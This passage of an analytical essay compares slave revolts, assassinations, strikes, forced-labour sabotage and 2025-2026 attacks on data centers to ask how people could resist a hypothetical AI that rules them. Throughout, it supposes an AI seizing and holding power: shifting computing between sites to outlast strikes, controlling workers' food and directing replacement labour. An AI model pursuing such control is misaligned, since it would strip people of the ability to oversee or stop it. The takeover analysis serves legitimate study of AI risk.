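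Whites also punished people who had done nothing. After Turner's revolt, militiamen and other whites killed black people without trial. US Deadly Events' *White response to Turner revolt, Blacks killed without trial* collects estimates of the number killed, most of them between thirty and fifty-five. By one account, Virginia militia beheaded about fifteen people to terrorize the rest. The dead included a man who had helped whites during the revolt and another who was carrying a message for his owner. Although they were defending slaveholders, troops from Greensville executed a man named Alfred over the objections of his owner, Levi Waller.

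Killing a master did not usually help the killer either. An heir took over and might divide the estate and sell people away from their families. The women in Taylor's book wanted personal justice for beatings, sexual assault, crushing work or the threat of sale, and none of them killed to free herself or anyone else. Because so many of these killings were private revenge, they are weak evidence of how a campaign against the whole class of masters would have gone.

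### The household of Pedanius Secundus

When a slave murdered his master, Roman custom required the execution of every slave living under the same roof, and the senate reinforced this rule with a decree in AD 10. Tacitus's *Annals* describes the most notorious case. In AD 61, a slave murdered Lucius Pedanius Secundus, the prefect responsible for keeping order in the city, in his own house. Tacitus was unsure whether the motive was Pedanius's refusal to free the man after agreeing on a price or their rivalry for the same lover. Pedanius had four hundred slaves, and all of them faced execution under the rule.

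A crowd surrounded the senate house to protect the slaves. Some senators also thought the penalty excessive, but the jurist Gaius Cassius defended it. He argued that the killer had needed to get a weapon, pass the night watch, open the bedroom door and carry in a light, so somebody must have noticed. He said that slaves would report a plot if they knew they would die with their master. Romans now owned people from many nations with strange religions or none, he argued, and only fear could hold them. Cassius admitted that innocent people would die, but said that brave soldiers also died when every tenth man in a defeated army was killed.

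No single senator dared to answer him, though many called out in pity for the women, the young and the large number who were plainly innocent. The senate upheld the sentence. People with stones and torches then prevented officials from carrying it out, until the emperor Nero rebuked them in an edict and lined the road with soldiers while the four hundred went to their deaths. One senator also wanted to deport the freedmen who had lived in the house, but Nero refused to make the old custom crueler.

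Tacitus wrote about half a century later, and ancient historians composed speeches for the people they wrote about, so the speech is better evidence of how Roman masters reasoned than of what Cassius said. The rule gave everyone who could reach the master a reason to protect him. It might have stopped many plots that nobody recorded, but it did not stop this one, and it could do little to deter a man who was ready to die and did not care about the other slaves.

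Pedanius's heirs also lost four hundred slaves under the rule. They could bear the loss because traders sold slaves in large numbers and because Rome did not depend on that one household. The rule worked only because soldiers from outside the house obeyed orders while a crowd of free people tried to stop them. Nero would have had a harder choice if the four hundred had been the only people able to repair the soldiers' weapons.

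Seneca, who had been Nero's tutor and adviser, later discussed the proverb "As many slaves, so many enemies", which Schwarz quotes at the start of his book. Seneca thought masters made slaves their enemies by treating them cruelly. Neither his advice nor the murder of Pedanius weakened slavery. Pedanius was one of the most powerful men in Rome, and the emperor appointed another prefect to replace him.

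### When an assassin kills a head of government

A national leader is harder to replace than one slaveholder among thousands. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, uses assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 to measure how much difference a leader's death makes. It compares attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries that had lost a leader with countries that had not could mislead, because assassins may be more active when a country is already in trouble.

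Once somebody has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the target dies is largely a matter of luck. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Because luck matters so much, what happened after failed attempts is a reasonable guide to what would have happened if the leaders who were killed had survived.

Jones and Olken found 298 attempts to assassinate leaders, of which 251 were serious, meaning that the attacker used the weapon. Fifty-nine leaders died. After an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy than after a failed attempt, and the effect was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no clear effect on institutions. Successful assassinations seemed to make small wars worse, and there was weaker evidence that they ended large ones sooner.

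So whether an autocrat survives can matter a great deal, because another person in the same office may act differently. But a gap of 13 percentage points means that about one killing in eight produced a move toward democracy that would not otherwise have happened. Even in those cases, the old ruling group might have kept much of its wealth and many of its offices. Part of the gap may also come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives an attack has a reason to tighten his control.

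An AI ruler restored from a stored file after an attack would resemble the leaders who survived more than those who died. Based on the study, workers would have little reason to expect political change from an attack that only interrupts such a ruler, and some reason to fear a crackdown. However, no leader in the data was completely unable to act for six months and then returned unharmed, so the comparison is loose.

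Leaders were also much more likely to be killed than slaveholders. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader's chance of assassination was nearly 1% a year in the 1910s and has been below 0.3% more recently. Even 0.3% is about sixty times the recorded Virginia rate of 4.8 per 100,000, and about six times what that rate would be if nine in ten killings went unrecorded. Leaders have better guards than planters did, but many more people want to kill them, and a single death can change a country. An AI that ruled from a few well-known buildings would attract attackers for the same reason.

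These figures cover attacks by anyone, including soldiers, rivals and strangers in a crowd, so they do not measure how vulnerable leaders are to attack by their own staff. They also concern the loss of one leader. A single attack that kills the leader and dozens of senior officials might also remove the people who would normally choose a successor or take his place.

### Iran after February 28, 2026

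On February 28, 2026, a US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. According to CBS News' *Iran names new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, Iranian state media reports*, the same strike also killed about forty other high-ranking officials.

The regime replaced Khamenei in eight days. On March 8, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose his son Mojtaba, who had never held elected office but had worked in his father's office for years. Mojtaba also had close ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that also controls much of the economy. Israel's intelligence agency had already announced that whoever Iran chose, "his fate has been decreed."

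Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that the strike that killed his father also killed his wife and son and injured him, and that he communicates only in writing or through deputies. In July, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that he had missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and had not sent even a written message. Officials have said he is absent for security reasons. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* adds that President Masoud Pezeshkian has described difficulty communicating with him. Hiding well enough to be safe from missiles may also make a ruler hard for his own government to consult.

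Observers disagree about who is in charge. Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, argues that the new leader is consolidating power. In August Khamenei chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, to run the Supreme National Security Council, in effect making him the leader's representative on war and peace. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in early December that the Guards were "calling the shots" and could remove Khamenei if they wanted to.

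Gulf News' *‘They are calling the shots’* notes that Ratcliffe did not disclose the intelligence behind this view, and that Khamenei himself could equally be responsible for the rise of military men. Formally, only the Assembly of Experts can dismiss him, not the Guards. The council's decisions take effect only once he confirms them, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*. Written orders still go out in his name, but outsiders can hardly tell how many are his.

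Both accounts describe a regime still governing after nine months of war, blockade and broken diplomacy. On November 30 Rezaei said on CNN that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States accepted seven conditions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making the decisions since the killing. It also quoted President Trump as saying that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders and that he found the third "very rational."

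The killing may well have moved power from clerics to soldiers, which would be a large change within the ruling group, but it did not end the group's rule. Based on Jones and Olken's results, we would expect a ruling group to survive in most cases, although this was a harsher test than an ordinary assassination because so many officials died together. But nine months is a short time, and a state at war can hold together for reasons unrelated to how well it replaces its dead.

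Foreign air forces carried out the strike, so the case doesn't show whether a ruler's own servants could do the same. It is better evidence about how a state replaces officials who are killed. Iran could withstand losing forty senior officials because it had others who already knew the work, and some of them, like Rezaei, had been doing it for decades. The war also brought strikes on data centers.

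## Historical cases of workers who destroyed or stopped their rulers' property

Workers have sometimes achieved more by destroying their rulers' property or refusing to run it than by killing a master or a head of government, which usually left the ruling group in power. The largest slave uprising in Britain's Atlantic empire took hold on December 27, 1831, when enslaved people set fire to the Kensington estate, in the hills above Montego Bay, Jamaica.

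### Fire in Jamaica

Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved man and Baptist deacon in Jamaica, had followed London's campaign against slavery. Rumors were spreading that Britain had already granted freedom and that the planters were withholding it. Sharpe and his followers swore to strike until they received wages, but within days the strike had become an armed revolt. Barnes estimates in *Revolutionary Jamaica* that between 20,000 and 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people rebelled.

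Fourteen white people died. Jamaica's Assembly put the property losses at £1,154,589, which may be too high because planters were claiming compensation. The rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, according to *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022). In St. James, the worst-hit parish, fire damaged or destroyed the residences on 98 of 103 affected properties and the sugar works on about forty.

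The rebels usually told white people to leave before they burned a house, and no witness reported a death in any of the fires. One rebel, Edward Parnther, reportedly asked, "what is masters house but mortar and stones". The rebels wanted to drive the planters out more than to kill them. Burning the houses left owners and overseers with nowhere to live, and burning the sugar works meant no one could send the strikers back to make sugar.

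Fire also suited people who had few guns. Enslaved workers tended fires every day to cook and to boil cane juice, so they already had the skill and the materials. Planters could not have kept them from learning to manage fire without giving up sugar production, just as an AI ruler could not keep its technicians from learning how its servers work.

Over the whole of 1830, arsonists set 235 fires in four southern English counties. They mostly burned barns, haystacks and threshing machines, and they wanted better wages from farmers they would keep working for. In Jamaica, rebels burned 207 properties in about four weeks, and many hoped to have no employer.

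Some rebels expected to need the buildings. At the Unity Hall estate, one man said he had told others to spare the mill and boiling house because they would be "useful to them if the Country came good". Barnes adds that the rebels left the cane standing so they could harvest it for themselves. Workers who hoped to use an AI ruler's data centers after its fall would have a similar reason to spare them. The evidence for these motives is less reliable than the evidence of what burned, because it comes from trial records, in which defendants and witnesses spoke under threat of execution.

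Regular troops and militia put down the revolt within weeks, with help from the Maroons, descendants of escaped slaves who were allied with the colonial government. Ward puts the number of enslaved people killed at around 500, or about 36 for each white death. Courts tried 627 people and executed more than half. They prosecuted only a handful on each estate, often drivers and skilled craftsmen, which frightened everyone without depleting the workforce. Where the sugar works burned, the workers' own houses usually burned too, and militiamen or soldiers probably lit most of those fires.

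Many enslaved people had tried to stop the burning because they expected the planters to punish everyone on the estate. Once a building was on fire, even people who had opposed it had less to gain by staying out of the revolt, because the planters would treat them as rebels too. Bands of rebels traveled from estate to estate and set fires to force others to choose sides. The threat of group punishment may therefore prevent an attack, but if the attack happens anyway, the same threat can make the revolt larger.

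The masters had little warning. Ward found that in the 1820s, enslaved people on the estates that later rebelled usually ran away less often than the Jamaican average, and courts convicted fewer of them. An AI ruler that judged its workers by how often they broke rules might also fail to foresee a revolt, although it could hear far more of what they said to each other.

In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in British colonies. Ward attributes the vote to the revolt and to Parliament's wish to prevent more disorder, and also calls it the triumph of a campaign that had begun in the 1780s. Barnes gives the rebels more credit, arguing that they forced Parliament to act. Planters had also attacked white missionaries, which angered members of Parliament. The freed people still had to work for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838.

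The revolt failed in Jamaica but helped to end slavery because the planters answered to a government in London. An AI ruler might answer to nobody, in which case workers who damaged a tenth of its property and lost the fight could expect help only if a rival state or another AI had its own reasons to give it.

### Saint-Domingue

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, the masters lost both their estates and their power. In 1791 the colony had about half a million enslaved people and roughly 60,000 free people, about half of them white. A slave revolt began in the north that August. Within about two months, rebels had destroyed some 180 of the colony's roughly 800 sugar plantations and hundreds more that grew coffee or indigo. Estimates of the number of white people they killed in those months range from several hundred to 4,000.

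Enslaved people far outnumbered their masters in Jamaica too, so numbers alone do not explain why the outcomes differed. The free people of Saint-Domingue were already fighting each other. White colonists had split over the French Revolution, and most opposed equal rights for free people of color. When France went to war with Britain and Spain in 1793, French officials in the colony needed soldiers and offered enslaved people freedom if they fought. France abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794.

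By that time many of the former rebels belonged to disciplined armies, and one of their generals, Toussaint Louverture, came to rule the colony. Beginning in 1802, Napoleon sent tens of thousands of soldiers to take it back, but yellow fever and fighting killed most of them. Haiti declared independence on January 1, 1804. Its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, then ordered the killing of most of the remaining French people.

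Barnes calls Saint-Domingue the only slave colony where enslaved people overthrew slavery directly. They burned a larger share of the sugar plantations than the Jamaican rebels did, but it probably mattered more that nobody managed to rescue the masters. Jamaica's planters had a loyal army, while the government in Saint-Domingue first needed the rebels and then failed to defeat them. An AI ruler facing a local revolt would also depend on outside help, which might come from human allies or from machines it controlled at other sites.

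Louverture wanted to keep the plantations because he needed the money from exports, and he used his army to make former slaves go on working in the fields. People who overthrew an AI ruler might also find its data centers too valuable to leave idle, and workers could end up serving the machines' new owner.

### Owners who lived elsewhere

Many masters were far from the fires. John Baillie owned Roehampton, a St. James estate that was heavily damaged in January 1832, but he lived in Montagu Square in London. The people he enslaved could ruin his property but could not reach him. He died that October, and the government later paid his side £5,745 in compensation for 322 people enslaved on the estate, or nearly £18 each. The enslaved people themselves received nothing.

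The British Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders when it abolished slavery. In 1825 France made Haiti promise to pay 150 million francs to compensate former colonists who had lost property there. A planter who lost an estate could therefore still have an income and friends in government who would help him recover part of the loss.

An AI ruler would have much more to lose in a fire than a human master, because it runs on some of its property. Jamaica had at least 15,000 white residents, so the revolt killed at most about one in a thousand of them, but it damaged one sugar estate in ten. If the planters' survival had depended on their boiling houses as an AI's depends on its servers, the revolt would have hurt them about a hundred times as much. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the rebels were trying to burn buildings and mostly not trying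 to kill. Still, it is a reason to judge an AI's exposure by the damage to sugar works rather than by the harm to planters.

Losing a tenth of its hardware would not necessarily end an AI's rule. In the earlier example of twenty equal sites, the AI would still have eighteen and could keep control even if it needed twelve. But the damage in Jamaica was uneven, and St. James alone accounted for 55% of the claimed losses. An AI ruler that kept most of its hardware in one region could lose far more than a tenth in a revolt of the same size.

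Most people who worked for an AI ruler would be far from its servers, as workers often are from an absentee owner. Miners in Chile could wreck a mine, but the AI would keep running in data centers thousands of miles away and might not need the missing copper for months or years. Only people who worked on the data centers, or on their power and cooling, could disable it quickly.

Planters who rebuilt needed the labor of the people who had burned the works, and they could force them to work because the army had won. An AI ruler that could neither force nor pay people to make repairs might never recover from even a modest loss.

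### Power cuts in Northern Ireland

Workers can also stop machines without destroying them. On January 1, 1974, a power-sharing Executive of unionists and nationalists took office in Northern Ireland. The agreement behind it also proposed a Council of Ireland, which many Protestants feared would lead to a united Ireland. A small group of Protestant workers, the Ulster Workers' Council, called a general strike against the agreement, starting on May 15.

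*Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) reports that an overwhelming majority of the workforce turned up on the first morning of the strike, and that one strike leader's wife asked him why he was not at work. The council's only success was in the power stations, which had cut supply to 60% of the normal level by lunchtime. Anderson calls the first days a lock-out rather than a strike because factories closed and sent people home.

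Armed Protestant groups did much to enforce the strike. They blocked roads, threatened people who tried to work and sealed off the port of Larne, which gave them control of the route to the largest power station. During the strike they killed 39 civilians, 33 of them with bombs in Dublin and Monaghan. The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike* acknowledges the intimidation but also describes widespread support, and reports that 3,000 shipyard workers voted for the strike. According to Anderson, however, the organizers asked the shipyard workers only whether they opposed the agreement, then told them they were on strike.

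The strikers reduced the power supply gradually. Ernest Baird, a politician who supported them, told the region's Assembly that the stations were producing about 725 megawatts and that the strikers would first cut this to about 400. He said the government would have to decide who went without power, and so would be responsible for any hardship. The argument was absurd, but Anderson reports that by the end many Protestants did blame the Executive. The strikers also issued permits for essential services and petrol, which made them look rather like a government.

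CAIN's *Chronology of some relevant events prior to the UWC strike* shows how few options the Executive had. On the fourth day, it learned that the Army could not run the power stations without the usual staff. By the sixth day, output had fallen to about a third of normal. On the thirteenth day, soldiers took over 21 petrol stations, and the strikers responded by threatening to stop all essential services. The Irish Times' *Power-sharing executive dealt a fatal blow after just three days* reports that the strikers ordered electricity cut to 10%, and that nobody tried to take the power stations from them.

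Time's *Northern Ireland* noted that a complete blackout would have stopped the pumps at water and sewage plants. Brian Faulkner, who led the Executive, resigned on May 28, the fourteenth day of the strike. Britain had 16,500 troops in the region, but they lacked the skills that the strikers had withdrawn.

The strikers won only part of what they wanted. History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* notes that they called off the strike without getting the new elections they had demanded. Britain then governed the region directly from London. The Executive was also a weak opponent. Parties opposed to the agreement had won eleven of the region's twelve seats in the British Parliament that February, and the Executive depended on an army it did not command.

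Three years later, another group of Protestant politicians and armed men tried the same thing and failed. According to Lynn's *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*, police recorded about 1,000 complaints of intimidation in the first three days. But workers at Ballylumford, the station that supplied about two thirds of the region's electricity, refused to shut it down while other people were still working. The strike collapsed after less than two weeks.

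The government was also better prepared. Phoenix's *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* describes official papers in which an army officer recommended seizing oil refineries and other important sites. Officials later thought the strike failed mainly because it had no single clear aim to unite unionists. Men were also more afraid of losing their jobs than in 1974.

The staff of one power station had much the same physical control over the region in both years, but used it against the government only once. An AI ruler might therefore be safe for long periods despite being easy to stop, as long as the few people able to stop it were content or divided. It would be in danger if they changed their minds together, and one unpopular decision might be enough to cause that.

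### Coal and oil

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that control over energy gave ordinary people much of their political power. Workers had demanded better lives long before the age of coal, but Mitchell writes, in a passage quoted in *Democracy and fossil fuels*, that they had lacked an effective way to make the powerful listen. Coal gave them one because it moved from a few mines, along a few railways and canals, to nearly every factory and home. A strike by miners or railway workers could cut off that supply.

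Oil production needs fewer workers than coal mining, and supervisors can watch them more easily because they work above ground. Oil flows through pipelines and is light enough to ship across oceans, so a buyer can often replace a supply that has stopped. *Fueling the neoliberal turn* (Smith-Nonini and Nonini, 2014) concludes that labor lost leverage over energy production as a result.

According to Mitchell, governments wanted this result. Morris (2017), in *McJihad*, retells how Winston Churchill moved the Royal Navy from coal to oil and wrote, after the strikes of 1911 and 1912, that the threat of a general strike "must be dealt with". Mitchell also argues that American planners encouraged Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War, partly to weaken coal miners.

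The Ulster strike is a problem for a simple version of Mitchell's argument. Harry Murray, one of its leaders, thought that oil mattered more than electricity, and petrol shortages did much to bring the region to a halt. In 1977, some oil depots stopped moving fuel completely, and deliveries fell to about 5% of normal for a time. Strikes by Iranian oil workers also helped to bring down the Shah in 1978 and 1979. Oil workers can evidently have great power at refineries, depots and ports, where a few workers handle the supply. Mitchell is more convincing when he argues that rulers respond by looking for supplies that fewer workers can interrupt.

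An AI ruler would have the same incentive and perhaps more ways to act on it. If another site had spare chips, the AI could move computing work there from a site on strike over fiber-optic cable, far faster than a tanker can change course. Electricity is harder to reroute because it needs existing power lines. Power workers might therefore keep their leverage over an AI longer than the staff of any one data center, at least until the AI had its own generators and machines to maintain them.

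### Forced labor at Mittelbau-Dora

The power workers in Belfast could go home at night and did not risk execution by the British government. Germany's arms industry in the Second World War is a harsher test of whether people who work with complicated machines can resist. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, counts seven million foreign workers in Germany in 1944, nearly all of them forced, and another 700,000 people in SS concentration camps. Some of their labor went into every German weapon made after 1942.

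The best-known factory assembled V-2 missiles in tunnels near Nordhausen. In August 1943, after British bombers hit the missile development center at Peenemünde, the SS brought prisoners from Buchenwald to enlarge the tunnels. Thousands slept underground beside the blasting, with little water and with oil barrels for toilets. Their camp, Dora, later became the center of the Mittelbau camp system. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* puts the death toll by the beginning of April 1944 at nearly six thousand, including prisoners the SS sent away to die elsewhere.

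Missile assembly began in late December 1943. Between 5,000 and 6,000 prisoners worked on it in twelve-hour shifts alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians. From September 1944 the factory produced between 600 and 700 missiles a month but never reached its target of 900. Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp* gives a total of 4,575 between August 1944 and March 1945, an average of about 570 a month. The SS and the company used terror to make starving people assemble one of the most complicated machines of the time.

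According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, a secret prisoner organization in the camp aimed to delay production and sabotage the missiles. Most sabotage was the work of individuals, and its effect is hard to measure. Many V-2s failed, but they had so many technical faults that the museum does not think sabotage explains the failures. Output fell short of the target by between a fifth and a third. Sabotage can account for only part of that, since political decisions also disrupted production and an aircraft-engine company took over 40% of the tunnels. Prisoners may also have spoiled an unknown number of missiles that the factory counted as finished.

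The SS also had trouble telling sabotage from other causes of failure in the V-2. A bad weld in a missile that blew up might have been due to a saboteur, an exhausted prisoner or a poor design. The guards often hanged people for sabotage with little proof. The missile's faults must have hidden some real sabotage, but they also led to the hanging of innocent prisoners. An AI ruler might be better at finding the cause of a fault.

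Surveillance and killing increased as the war went on. In November 1944 the Gestapo investigated an alleged plot among Soviet prisoners and used it to break up the resistance leadership, including German communists who held administrative jobs in the camp. After about twenty Soviet prisoners tried to break out of the camp jail in March 1945, the SS hanged 57 Soviets in one day and, later that month, another 60 over two days. The production lines still ran smoothly almost until work stopped on April 1.

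Skill earned the assembly workers slightly better treatment. The company supplied shoes and paid bonuses in canteen vouchers. In June 1944 its directors told German employees to stop beating prisoners and stabbing them with sharp instruments. The SS gave the most dangerous jobs to less skilled prisoners and moved worn-out prisoners to harsher camps. Useful prisoners could survive longer, but they could not bargain over whether the factory ran.

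The engineers also made individual prisoners less important. According to a University of Alabama in Huntsville history of the program, they adapted the V-2's design for assembly by prison labor, and some reported suspected saboteurs to the SS. More than 20,000 of the 60,000 people sent to the Mittelbau camps died. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2 program, about twice as many as died in V-2 strikes.

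The Dora camp, where prisoners built V-2 missiles, lasted less than two years. About a third of the prisoners died, and the SS could replace them with others from all over Europe. A ruler that needed the same technicians for decades could not let a third of them die. The SS guards also did not depend on the missiles for their own safety, and would still have had their rifles and food if every V-2 had failed. An AI ruler's technicians would be handling the servers that kept it in power, so a smaller amount of sabotage could do it much more harm.

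### Replacements and endurance

Workers who controlled important machines had the most power when nobody else could run them. In 1974 the soldiers could clear a road or guard a petrol pump, but they could not take over a power station such as Ballylumford. At Dora, the Germans who designed the missile were on the rulers' side and could teach new prisoners to assemble it. An AI ruler would be in a similar position to the rulers at Dora once it could direct unskilled replacements through an earpiece. Until then, its technicians would be harder to replace, like the staff at Ballylumford.

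Workers also need to hold out longer than their ruler. The papers that Phoenix describes record about 200,000 new welfare claims during the 1974 strike, so the British state was supporting many of the strikers' families while the strike brought down the Executive. Enslaved people in Jamaica could stop work more easily because they grew much of their own food on small plots. Soldiers destroyed many of those plots during the reprisals. The prisoners at Dora, by contrast, depended on the SS for all their food.

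An AI ruler that controlled its workers' food could put them in a position closer to that of the Dora prisoners, even if they were the only people who could keep it running. The outcome of a stoppage might then depend on how long each side could hold out. If the AI had six months of fuel and spare parts and the workers had a week's food, the workers would probably have to give in. If the AI's cooling system could run for only two days without them, a week's food might be enough to outlast it.

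## Attacks on data centers and accidents inside them

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers around the world into regions. Each region has several *availability zones*, separate sites that can take over from one another. On March 1, 2026, the day after the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Iran began attacking Amazon's sites in the Gulf with drones. These attacks and others like them are good evidence of how much a single act can destroy and how long repairs take. They are weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could reach an AI ruler's hardware, because the attackers were soldiers in another country, while the ruler's technicians would already be inside the building.

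### Iran's strikes on Amazon

News reports give different dates and counts, but Amazon's own notices resolve most of the differences. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), an archive of the notices about the Emirates, puts the first strike at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, or 4:30 p.m. local time. Objects hit the building and started a fire. About seventeen hours later, a second zone in the Emirates lost power. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a similar archive, shows that a zone in Bahrain failed within minutes of that. It was then the morning of March 2 in the Gulf but still the evening of March 1 at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, which may be why reports differ by a day.

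Amazon later confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the Emirates directly and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing close to it, which makes three damaged sites in the first two days. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles hit the site and that Iranian state media called it "destroyed."

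Totals for the whole war are less certain. UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, citing CNN, reports that Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region by early August. According to Kommersant's *Новый метод войны*, Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai in April, but the city's authorities denied it. Any total depends on whether it includes such claims and whether it counts repeat attacks on the same building separately.

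The first strike did little harm to customers who had spread their work across several zones. Amazon's main storage service can keep working after losing a whole zone, and it did for most of a day. After the second zone failed, many attempts to store or retrieve files also failed. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, although servers already running in the third zone mostly kept working. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly sixty Amazon services went down.

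TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard disaster recovery plans failed because two of three zones were lost together. Those plans work well against unrelated accidents, but a war can disable several zones at once.

The second site in the Emirates was lost seventeen hours after the first. If crews had restored the first site in that time, the region might have kept working. But the fire department had shut off the building's power, and hours later Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn it back on.

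Amazon repeatedly lengthened its repair estimates. On March 1 it expected to reconnect the first site within several hours, and on March 2 it expected recovery to take at least a day. By April 30 it expected several months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The war caused some of the delay, because Amazon had to make sure its crews could work safely and Iran attacked Bahrain again before the repairs there were finished.

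On September 15 Amazon announced that some customer data was permanently lost. In the Emirates, it could not restore data stored only in one of the three zones, though it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it could not restore data stored only in that region. Amazon's notices refer to one zone and one entire region, although Mint describes the data as held at two affected facilities.

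Most customers lost their local service but not their data. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces Amazon's notices, including its statement that most customers in Bahrain had moved to other regions before the second zone failed there in April. Others restored backups or copied whatever they could still reach. MongoDB, a database company that rented Amazon's servers, posted updates in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On April 1 it urged its customers in both countries to move immediately instead of waiting for repairs.

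Moving a customer's work to another region resembles a political succession more than repairing a building does. Iran's ruling group replaced its dead leader in eight days, and most of Amazon's Bahrain customers moved to other regions within weeks, although Amazon had not restored the Bahrain region after nine months. Sentivel's copy of the status page shows two regions with major outages and more than twenty working normally. An AI ruler that lost two regions could continue to rule from the others if they had enough capacity for the displaced running copies. They might not have enough at first. Within hours of the first strike, Amazon warned that demand in the undamaged zones was making customers wait for some types of servers.

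EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite the damage. Amazon still could not restore service in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates, and did not expect to give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027. In early December, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026), Mohsen Rezaei said that Iran had drawn up a list of American economic targets in the region.

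### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed a data center in Kyiv belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that the attack affected only about one customer in twenty. The company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian machines.

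Ukraine began attacking data centers belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, on October 8, according to Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*. Within a week, its drones had hit Yandex sites in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. The Kaluga campus was Yandex's largest data center, with 63 megawatts of power capacity and more than 3,800 server racks. The Russian state news agency TASS reported that the attack had put several of the campus's modules completely out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

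After the Sasovo strike, users had trouble with Yandex's email, file storage, payments and online shopping, although the company claimed its key services were still running. mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) describes delays and failures for thousands of businesses and households, including people waiting for food deliveries. Two of the data centers were still off in mid-October. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told the outlet that nobody knew how bad the damage was. Press accounts describe damaged equipment and interrupted service, but not a loss of customer data like Amazon's.

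Ukraine also struck a data center owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior manager there said the attack had not affected operations. Mint describes the building as still under construction, so it probably supported few operations at the time.

The Yandex strikes are closer to an attack on an AI ruler than the Amazon strikes are, because the damaged facilities housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips. It is unclear how many of those chips survived. Shakirov expects replacements to be hard to get because Russia has to import most of the equipment under sanctions and world demand is high. Kommersant values a data center with 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at more than $6 billion, but a buyer under sanctions may find the price less of a problem than finding a seller.

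Russian companies also had fewer places to move their work. MiroHost could use capacity in three other countries, but Russia's strict rules on keeping data in the country limit companies' ability to do the same. An AI that ruled a single country might have this difficulty if its neighbors refused to host it. One that ruled many countries, or had willing trading partners, could recover more like MiroHost did.

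### Accidents at Daejeon and Amazon

Accidents can also shut down data centers. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while a maintenance crew was working there. The fire directly damaged 96 government computer systems. Staff shut down the rest as a precaution, and the interior ministry eventually counted 709 systems out of service in total. Engineers had restored about 30% of the systems after two weeks and most of the others by mid-November.

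The worst permanent loss was a storage drive with 858 terabytes of officials' work files, which had no backup outside the building. A fire at a data center in Strasbourg in March 2021 had also taken down more than 3.6 million websites, and many customers lost data forever because their backups were in the same building, DW reports.

South Korea's government kept working throughout. Its officials could use telephones and paper, and none of them depended on a server in Daejeon to stay alive. If an AI ruler lost 709 systems, those systems might include some of the officials running its government.

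On October 20, 2025, an Amazon outage did much wider harm without damaging a building. A timing fault in the software that managed internet addresses left a central database service in Northern Virginia, which many other Amazon services relied on, without a working address. The region's zones still had power and working servers, but the fault affected all of them. Apps, banks and games in many countries stopped working. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) describes it as a global outage that "knocked out a chunk of the internet".

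The software fault disabled services across many buildings at once, and building more zones in the same region would not have helped. But Amazon's engineers restored service in about fifteen hours because the machines and stored data were intact. In Bahrain, where drones had wrecked the hardware, recovery took far longer. A fault like this may therefore stop an AI ruler everywhere at once, but for less than a day if people who understand the system want to restart it.

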